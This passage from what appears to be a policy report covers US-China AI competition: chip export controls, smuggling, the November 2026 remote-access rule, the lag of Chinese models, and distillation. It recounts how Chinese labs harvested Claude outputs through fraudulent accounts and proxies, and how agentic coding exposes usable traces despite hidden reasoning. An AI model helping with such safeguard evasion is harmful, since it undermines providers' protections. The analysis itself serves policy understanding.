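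The forecasts depend more on China's supply of HBM. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories process two million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least 12 times the 2028 forecast. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but it would be enough to train and run many powerful models.

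### What the MATCH Act would change

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would make it harder for China to expand production of processors and memory. The version introduced in April 2026 would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also restrict equipment and servicing for SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and two other Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If allied governments did not adopt matching controls, Washington could apply its own rules to their companies.

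The Netherlands already restricts exports of ASML's best DUV machines, but the company can still sell other DUV machines to China and service machines there. American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese factories, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The MATCH Act would prevent a future president from unilaterally lifting the core controls.

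On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, negotiators had softened the bill by replacing its ban on servicing with a requirement to get American permission. How much the bill slowed existing factories would therefore depend on how often officials gave permission.

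Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. A ban on new sales would leave SMIC's current production in place but make it harder to add more. It could slow CXMT more, because CXMT's plans for HBM depend on new factories that use the same kind of machine. The rapid growth forecast for Chinese memory production after 2028 would then look less likely, unless Chinese DUV machines became good enough to replace ASML's.

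The bill would also affect chips that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. It could not expand that production without new machines. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Like other controls, the bill would give Chinese factories a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers.

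Critics also warn that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy machines that ASML no longer services. China's experience with jet engines suggests that this would be slow, and China's own DUV machine still needs German lenses. A more immediate problem is that allies would have eight months to comply. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and they would have a strong reason to buy more before the deadline.

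## Smuggling, rented computing and retaliation: how well the controls are enforced

Together, the AI chips that Chinese companies own or rent have several times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. They include Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and American chips in foreign data centres. Until November 2026, American rules did little to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

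### Where China's computing power comes from

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the chips China had bought, smuggled, made or rented were equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, compared with about 20 million worldwide. It gave a 90 percent chance that China's total was between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 16% |
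| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 16% |
| Rented abroad | more than 0.9 million | more than a third |
| Made in China (the remainder) | up to about 0.95 million | up to a third |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nearly half of it comes from the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the unit measures calculating speed. It doesn't account for the H20's fast memory, so the total understates how useful these chips are for running finished models.

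A second ChinaTalk article, published a day later under the same title, estimated China's chip stock from demand. It estimated that running models for all of China's users would take 237,000 H100-equivalents working constantly. Because chips that serve users work only about 55 percent of the time, about 431,000 are needed. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the total to roughly 560,000. The article assumed that these are only 20 percent of China's chips, with the rest in reserve, in transit or not yet running, which again gave 2.8 million.

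The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the 20 percent is a guess. The same method gives 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. It also seems unlikely that four-fifths of China's chips are idle when Chinese laboratories are turning customers away.

### Why estimates of the rented share differ

Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress puts China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 65 percent of the 2027 figure would come from chips designed in the United States. In November ChinaTalk published a new model in which China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of its supply, which implies a total of about 6 million, more than twice the April estimate. Part of the increase reflects actual growth, since data centres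 in Malaysia and Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 0.7 million between January and October.

| Estimate | Total (millions) | Rented (millions) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 | more than 0.9 | more than a third |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all chips | about 6 | 1.2 | a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, chips usable for frontier training | about 3.6 | 1.2 | a third |
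| Institute for Progress, forecast for 2027 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 32% |

The two November rows count the same rented chips, but one leaves out chips in small clusters. This cuts the total by about 40 percent without changing the rented part, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones do. The rented share therefore rises from a fifth to a third. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, so the one-third share is the better guide to how many frontier models Chinese companies can train. The one-fifth share is the better guide to how many users they can serve.

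The Institute for Progress also puts the figure at about a third, but for a different reason. It expected rented computing to almost triple in a year while the total less than doubled. It made that forecast before Washington restricted rentals.

### What investigators know about smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted, and scales that number up to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each is likely to sell.

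The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, which means each detected chip could represent as many as ten smuggled chips or as few as 1.25.

ChinaTalk's figure of about 450,000 covers the same period. The two estimates differ more on the chips' computing power than on their number, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

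Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company that sent them on to China. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China.

The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The American government has confirmed a criminal investigation. The missing chips allegedly went to China, but this is unproven, and Epoch AI's range of estimates for the case starts at zero.

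Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons too.

Smugglers generally use intermediaries to hide the real buyer, so enforcement depends partly on the countries the chips pass through. Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, though some of that trade may have moved elsewhere. Chinese law doesn't forbid reselling these chips, so enforcement has to happen before they reach China.

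Prices suggest the chips are still scarce. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Rising demand could also explain much of that increase.

### Why renting abroad seemed legal

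Companies that rented chips in Malaysia had less reason to hide. BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to chips going to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule left unclear whether this included renting chips to such a company. Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia to meet Chinese demand. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stressed that exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. The guidance dealt with companies that buy chips, and the law on renting them from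 an unrelated provider remained unsettled.

By then Chinese companies routinely rented computing power. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also takes the customer's ownership into account, so a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese.

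The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for single chips. ChinaTalk calculates that this equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train the V3 model it released in December 2024, on chips about as fast as the H100. A cluster of 760 would take about five months to do the same work. A cluster of that size is therefore enough for research and small models, but not for competitive frontier training.

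BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that operate as one, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

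The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review notes that an operator needs permission to start using installed chips for large Chinese customers. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Lin writes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027.

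The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips, whoever the final customer is, to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says these reports are due monthly. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia, but the limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to them there.

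The other main exemption covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. The operator must report this use, and the exemption excludes systems that generate content.

### Doubts about enforcement

The recommender exemption could be very large. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, said it could be "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne runs the two biggest data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of China's known rented chips are. It gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs recommender systems, and an inspector who sees a chip running cannot easily tell whether it is ranking videos or training a model.

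ChinaTalk estimated that all Chinese recommender systems together need about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Even if that is several times too low, an operator that claimed hundreds of thousands of chips for this purpose would deserve a closer look.

The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this.

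It is also unclear how keen the Commerce Department is to enforce the rule. Its announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS, the department's export control bureau, will review each application for a rental licence separately. It has not said what would count for or against an application, so it could approve many of them.

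Affected companies may also go to court. BIS earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it doubted its existing authority. It now says the 2023 rule already banned some of these arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this reading of earlier deals contestable. If a court rejected BIS's reading, BIS could lose the power to punish past rentals, and perhaps to control future ones.

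Still, large rented clusters are easier to police than smuggled chips. About 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, which are too large to hide. The United States can also press host governments. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

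ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the computing power China uses abroad. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to a disclosure by the House of Representatives on 19 November.

### How much time the rule might buy

ChinaTalk measures the rule's potential benefit to the United States in months of delay to Chinese companies' computing power, not to the quality of their models. A six-month delay, for example, would mean that these companies reach in December the computing power they would otherwise have had in June. The measure counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

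The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half of it would cause a delay of five or six months. If BIS granted most licences, or read the recommender exemption broadly, the delay might be only a month or two.

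Companies reacted before the February deadline. ChinaTalk reports that in early November Oracle dropped a deal to lease Tencent 100,000 chips, reportedly for five years. American officials had raised concerns, but the rule had not yet come out. Tencent has since warned of delays to its Hunyuan models, and Alibaba's chief executive said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

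Both companies are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they have income from other businesses. Hindustan Times reports that smaller laboratories are more exposed because they lose money and need new models to attract investors. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

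Zhipu's case is harder to interpret, because the chip rule probably doesn't account for all of the company's delay. Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that the model was late. One source said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. But a model due in November should have finished most of its training before the rule took effect, and existing rentals could continue until February. American laboratories had also been blocking attempts to train on their models' outputs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects that blocking to affect smaller updates sooner than the chip rule does.

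The rule did affect chipmaking immediately by closing a route that let foundries clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. TSMC and Samsung then paused some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites.

### The chips that Beijing keeps out

About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips are in Hong Kong because Beijing has not approved large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in November. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these chips would replace roughly half of the computing power China rents abroad. American export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the main obstacle is Beijing's approval.

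Beijing was already cautious in the autumn of 2025, when Chinese customs officers began inspecting shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips, including models that Washington allowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*. Authorities had reportedly told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the H20.

Chinese officials worry about depending on American technology, but they have let in some H200s, and several large internet companies have each received about 10,000. In July, The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total for training models, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run them. That would reserve the best foreign chips for training, which Chinese chips do worst, and guarantee Huawei a market for chips that run models.

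Part of China's chip shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice, which makes it harder to judge American controls by how short of chips Chinese companies are. Beijing could also soften the new rule by releasing the chips in Hong Kong if the shortage became too damaging. Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have found another legal supply, ordering more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with American rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

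### How rare earths stopped a rule on subsidiaries

China can also limit American controls by retaliating. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, to stop those companies from trading through them under other names.

Ten days later China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals used in products such as magnets for cars and weapons. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). China also agreed to issue general licences that would let American users and their suppliers buy rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.

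BIS (2025) scheduled the rule to return on 10 November 2026. During the suspension, exporters no longer needed a licence to sell to an unlisted subsidiary just because its parent was listed. This was the second time in 2025 that Washington gave up a restriction to get rare earths, after the controls on chip design software in the summer. Both times it kept its main limits on advanced chips and EUV machines, so the threat to withhold rare earths worked only against new measures.

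Until other countries build their own refineries, American officials have to consider what China might withhold if they close a gap in the controls. That applies to both writing and enforcing the remote-access rule.

### What location checks could add

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. In general, this works by having a server at a known place send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server there in less than about 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because congested networks also cause delays.

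Such checks would help most against smuggling. Officials now discover that chips are missing through inspections, informers or mismatched customs records, often long after the chips have gone. Regular checks could show within days that thousands of chips had stopped responding from the data centre that bought them. Governments could also use the checks to verify a treaty. But the checks could not recover missing chips, and they would do little about smuggled chips that have already been delivered and are kept offline.

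Location checks would not reveal who is renting a chip either. A company in Beijing can train a model on a processor in Johor without the processor leaving its reported location. To identify the user, BIS needs the data centre's customer records, and someone has to check that those records are true.

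## How far Chinese models lag, and what an American slowdown would change

In 2026, published estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones ranged from about six weeks to ten months. Even ten months is a smaller gap than researchers would expect given China's shortage of computing power. Chinese laboratories partly make up for this shortage by learning from American models, so they might also slow down if American companies did. How much they would slow depends on how much they learn this way.

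### Counting a lag in months

Researchers measure the lag in months by scoring models on a set of tests and finding when an American model first reached the current Chinese score. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index that accounts for each test's difficulty. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the leading American model was last at or below it. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

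OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. That 14-month lag is the longest since 2023. The shortest was four months, and the average was seven. At the end of 2025, China was about eight months behind, since no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

Chinese models fall a day further behind American ones each day until a better Chinese model comes out. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched an American one that was 64 days old. By 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, had appeared. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises this calculation by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models. He compares open-weight models with closed ones, which amounts to comparing China with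 America because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. He scores all of them on one fixed version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm sometimes changes its tests.

### Why the results differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) found that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

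Chinese models also lag less on tests whose questions are public. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that they were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese laboratories teach to the test, possibly without meaning to.

A single test can mislead even more. In August 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. But when Epoch AI combined several tests of cybersecurity skill, GLM-5.3 scored only as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute found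 a lag of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models. It had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Period | What the estimate compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, Epoch AI's index | 7 on average |
| January to May 2026 | open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI's index | 4 on average |
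| before June 2026 | Chinese and American models, public tests (Ihle) | 4 to 6 |
| before June 2026 | Chinese and American models, private tests (Ihle) | 8 to 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| October 2026 | open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | open-weight and closed models, fixed index (Raschka) | 3 |

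These backward-looking figures all measure how long ago American models passed the level that Chinese models have now. The time Chinese models will take to reach the present American level can be much longer. In July, scaling01 projected that no Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, until about March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months, twice the backward-looking figure. Mythos Preview was a large step forward, and a step like that does not affect the backward-looking lag until Chinese models come close to it.

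### The models that American companies keep back

Public comparisons date each model from its release, but companies use their best models internally first. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. A ChinaTalk analysis of what an American slowdown would do argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to the American lead, which raises the average from seven months to about nine. The two-month estimate is the author's own judgement.

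China can also seem to catch up when American companies hold models back. scaling01 thought this was the most likely reason Kimi K3 did well in July, when American companies were unsure what the law would let them release. By late November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of that gap comes from new tests in the index, on which Chinese models do slightly worse. But while American companies were holding back stronger models, anyone who looked only at public scores could easily have underestimated their lead.

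### From 16 times the computing power to 13 months

Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates from past progress that this advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk reports that IFP attributes the shorter actual lead to distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which IFP thinks cuts China's lag by about 6.5 months.

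In this calculation, each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings and gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds 3.25 months. If *R* is the American advantage in computing power, the expected lead in months is 3.25 × log₂*R*. Distillation recovers 6.5 months, or two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

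If an American rule halved the computing power of American laboratories and nothing else changed, their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, and the lead from computing power alone would fall by 3.25 months to 9.75. If distillation still recovered 6.5 months, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25. But distillation might recover a share of the lead instead of a fixed number of months. If it recovered half, the actual lead would fall by only 1.6 months, to about 4.9.

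| American advantage | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |
| 2 times | 3.25 months | less than none | 1.6 months |

These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not a forecast. The bottom row shows that the recovery can't be the same number of months for every size of cut, because a company can't overtake a model just by copying it. The last column is more plausible for large cuts.

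### What the calculation takes for granted

Astral Codex Ten treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years, which makes each doubling worth 3.6 to 7.2 months. By that conversion, halving American computing power could shorten the lead by about twice as much as in IFP's calculation, though the lead would also be longer to begin with.

How much lead a laboratory gains by doubling its computing power depends on how widely better methods spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If total capacity grew at that rate and more chips were the only source of progress, a laboratory with half as many chips would be nine months behind. A figure of 3.25 months per doubling therefore implies that most progress comes from better methods, and that Chinese laboratories get those methods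 too. If American companies could keep their methods secret, each doubling would give them a longer lead, and they would lose more of that lead by giving up computing power in a slowdown.

The ratio of 16 also applies only to leading laboratories. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. That ratio of roughly seven would imply a lead of about nine months from computing power alone. The national ratio leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but it includes American chips that do work unrelated to frontier models. The ratio between laboratories is probably the better guide to who builds the best model.

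A limit on all computing power might slow new models less than the calculation suggests, because a company could protect its research by serving fewer customers. Serving fewer customers would not help if the limit covered only training and experiments. If the limit were a fixed amount, American companies would lose another 3.25 months of their advantage each time Chinese laboratories doubled their own supply of computing power.

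### What distillation transfers

American companies now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is expensive because many attempts fail. A Chinese company that trains its own model on the finished American model's answers gets some of the benefit without running all those attempts itself.

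CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways a Chinese developer can use an American model to train its own, a practice the Washington think tank wants the US government to act against. The developer can have the American model write new training examples, show its step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from existing data, or grade another model's attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

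In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of these, mostly about software engineering and long tasks.

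OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that all three American companies consider it a breach of their terms of service (Toner (2026)). The figures come from companies that compete with the laboratories they accuse. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denies that it came from distillation.

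### How much distillation matters

Nobody has directly measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation, as CNAS accepts. Measuring it would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without American outputs, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models are closest to American ones in science and software, which are easy to distil but also the most profitable subjects, so either distillation or commercial focus could explain the pattern.

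CNAS relies on indirect evidence that distillation helps Chinese companies. They have spent heavily on it in a fiercely competitive market and worked hard to hide it, which they would be unlikely to do if it did not help. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The amount of text also seems large enough to matter. The 16 million exchanges contained an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its R1 model.

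That estimate of 150 to 400 billion comes from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he agrees that so much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he doubts that it is crucial or that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges will have a negligible effect on its models. Researchers have also found that training on another model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse.

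Beren Millidge, a researcher whose company, Zyphra, trains on other models' outputs, is more sceptical. He argues that distilled examples mostly give a model a head start, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, where the model must learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model can learn to reason this way without any worked examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay experts in the West. Millidge thinks the harder problems, which a company has to solve itself, are building varied practice tasks and grading the model's attempts reliably.

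A head start can still save a lot of computing power, and part of this disagreement is about how much. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), reviewed the few available experiments and concluded that distillation might let a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Results varied widely. Distillation reduced the computing power needed by more than a hundredfold on one mathematics test, but by only a few times on a science test. Ho also found that smaller models learned less from distillation.

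Ho's range includes IFP's fourfold saving, but also twofold and eightfold savings. At 3.25 months per doubling, distillation would shorten China's lag by about three to ten months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's central figure.

### What happened when the companies fought back

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning and blocking more suspicious accounts. This gave the first indication of how Chinese laboratories would manage without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic thinks these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's own testers tried to recover hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

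These safeguards were part of the reason for the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. They have slowed Moonshot too. This is evidence against Millidge's view that losing access would do little damage, but it comes from anonymous sources, and the November rule on rented chips may also have contributed to the delays. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4, a smaller model, in late November.

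The effect may not last. Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards", and Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Coding is especially hard to protect. When a model writes software, it usually edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, so the customer can see each step even if the reasoning is hidden. The tests also show which attempts worked, so a Chinese laboratory can train on the successful ones.

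### Limiting what American laboratories can use

Distillation is one of several ways to benefit from following the leader. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind another rider. A laboratory a few months behind can use methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy the same training data and practice tasks later for much less money, and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

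ChinaTalk applies this to two kinds of American slowdown. In one, the government limits what companies may use to build new models, such as computing power or AI that automates research. Amodei's proposed waiting period, during which a new model may not help build its successors, is one such limit. ChinaTalk expects these limits to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

Suppose copying American models always halves a Chinese laboratory's lag, so that a laboratory whose computing power alone would leave it 13 months behind is actually 6.5 months behind. American companies then work at half speed for a year and make six months' progress instead of 12. Without copying, the Chinese laboratory would still make 12 months' progress, and its lag would fall from 13 months to seven. Copying halves that to 3.5 months. The United States therefore loses three months of its lead, compared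 with six against a rival that did not depend on American models, because the slowdown also gives the Chinese laboratory less progress to copy.

At that rate the lead would disappear after 26 months, compared with 13 months against an independent rival. This assumes that copying recovers half the distance, which IFP estimated for the present and not for a period of slowdown. If Millidge is right that Chinese laboratories depend little on American outputs, the result would be much closer to 13 months.

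In this simple example, stopping distillation would lengthen the initial American lead but would not give American companies any more time at half speed. If they stopped all copying before they slowed down, they would begin with a 13-month lead. But Chinese laboratories would no longer slow down with them, so the lead would shrink by six months a year and still disappear after 26 months.

### Delaying the release of finished models

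In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep developing AI at full speed but spend longer testing each new model before releasing it, for example an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then have to learn from models that were six months older, so the balance between the two countries might not change much. According to ChinaTalk, the American lead could even grow if unreleased models are counted.

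The same assumption about copying gives a similar result. A laboratory that would be 13 months behind on its own now copies models that are six months behind the real frontier. Its true lag grows from 6.5 months to 9.5, halfway between six and 13, but it is only 3.5 months behind the best American model on sale. Public comparisons would then show China catching up while it was falling further behind.

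American customers would be worse off, since they would wait longer for better models while Chinese ones improved. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors. Delaying a release gives companies more time to stop criminals from misusing a new model, but it does not slow the development of more powerful AI inside the laboratories. A company could use the unreleased model to build the next one in the meantime.

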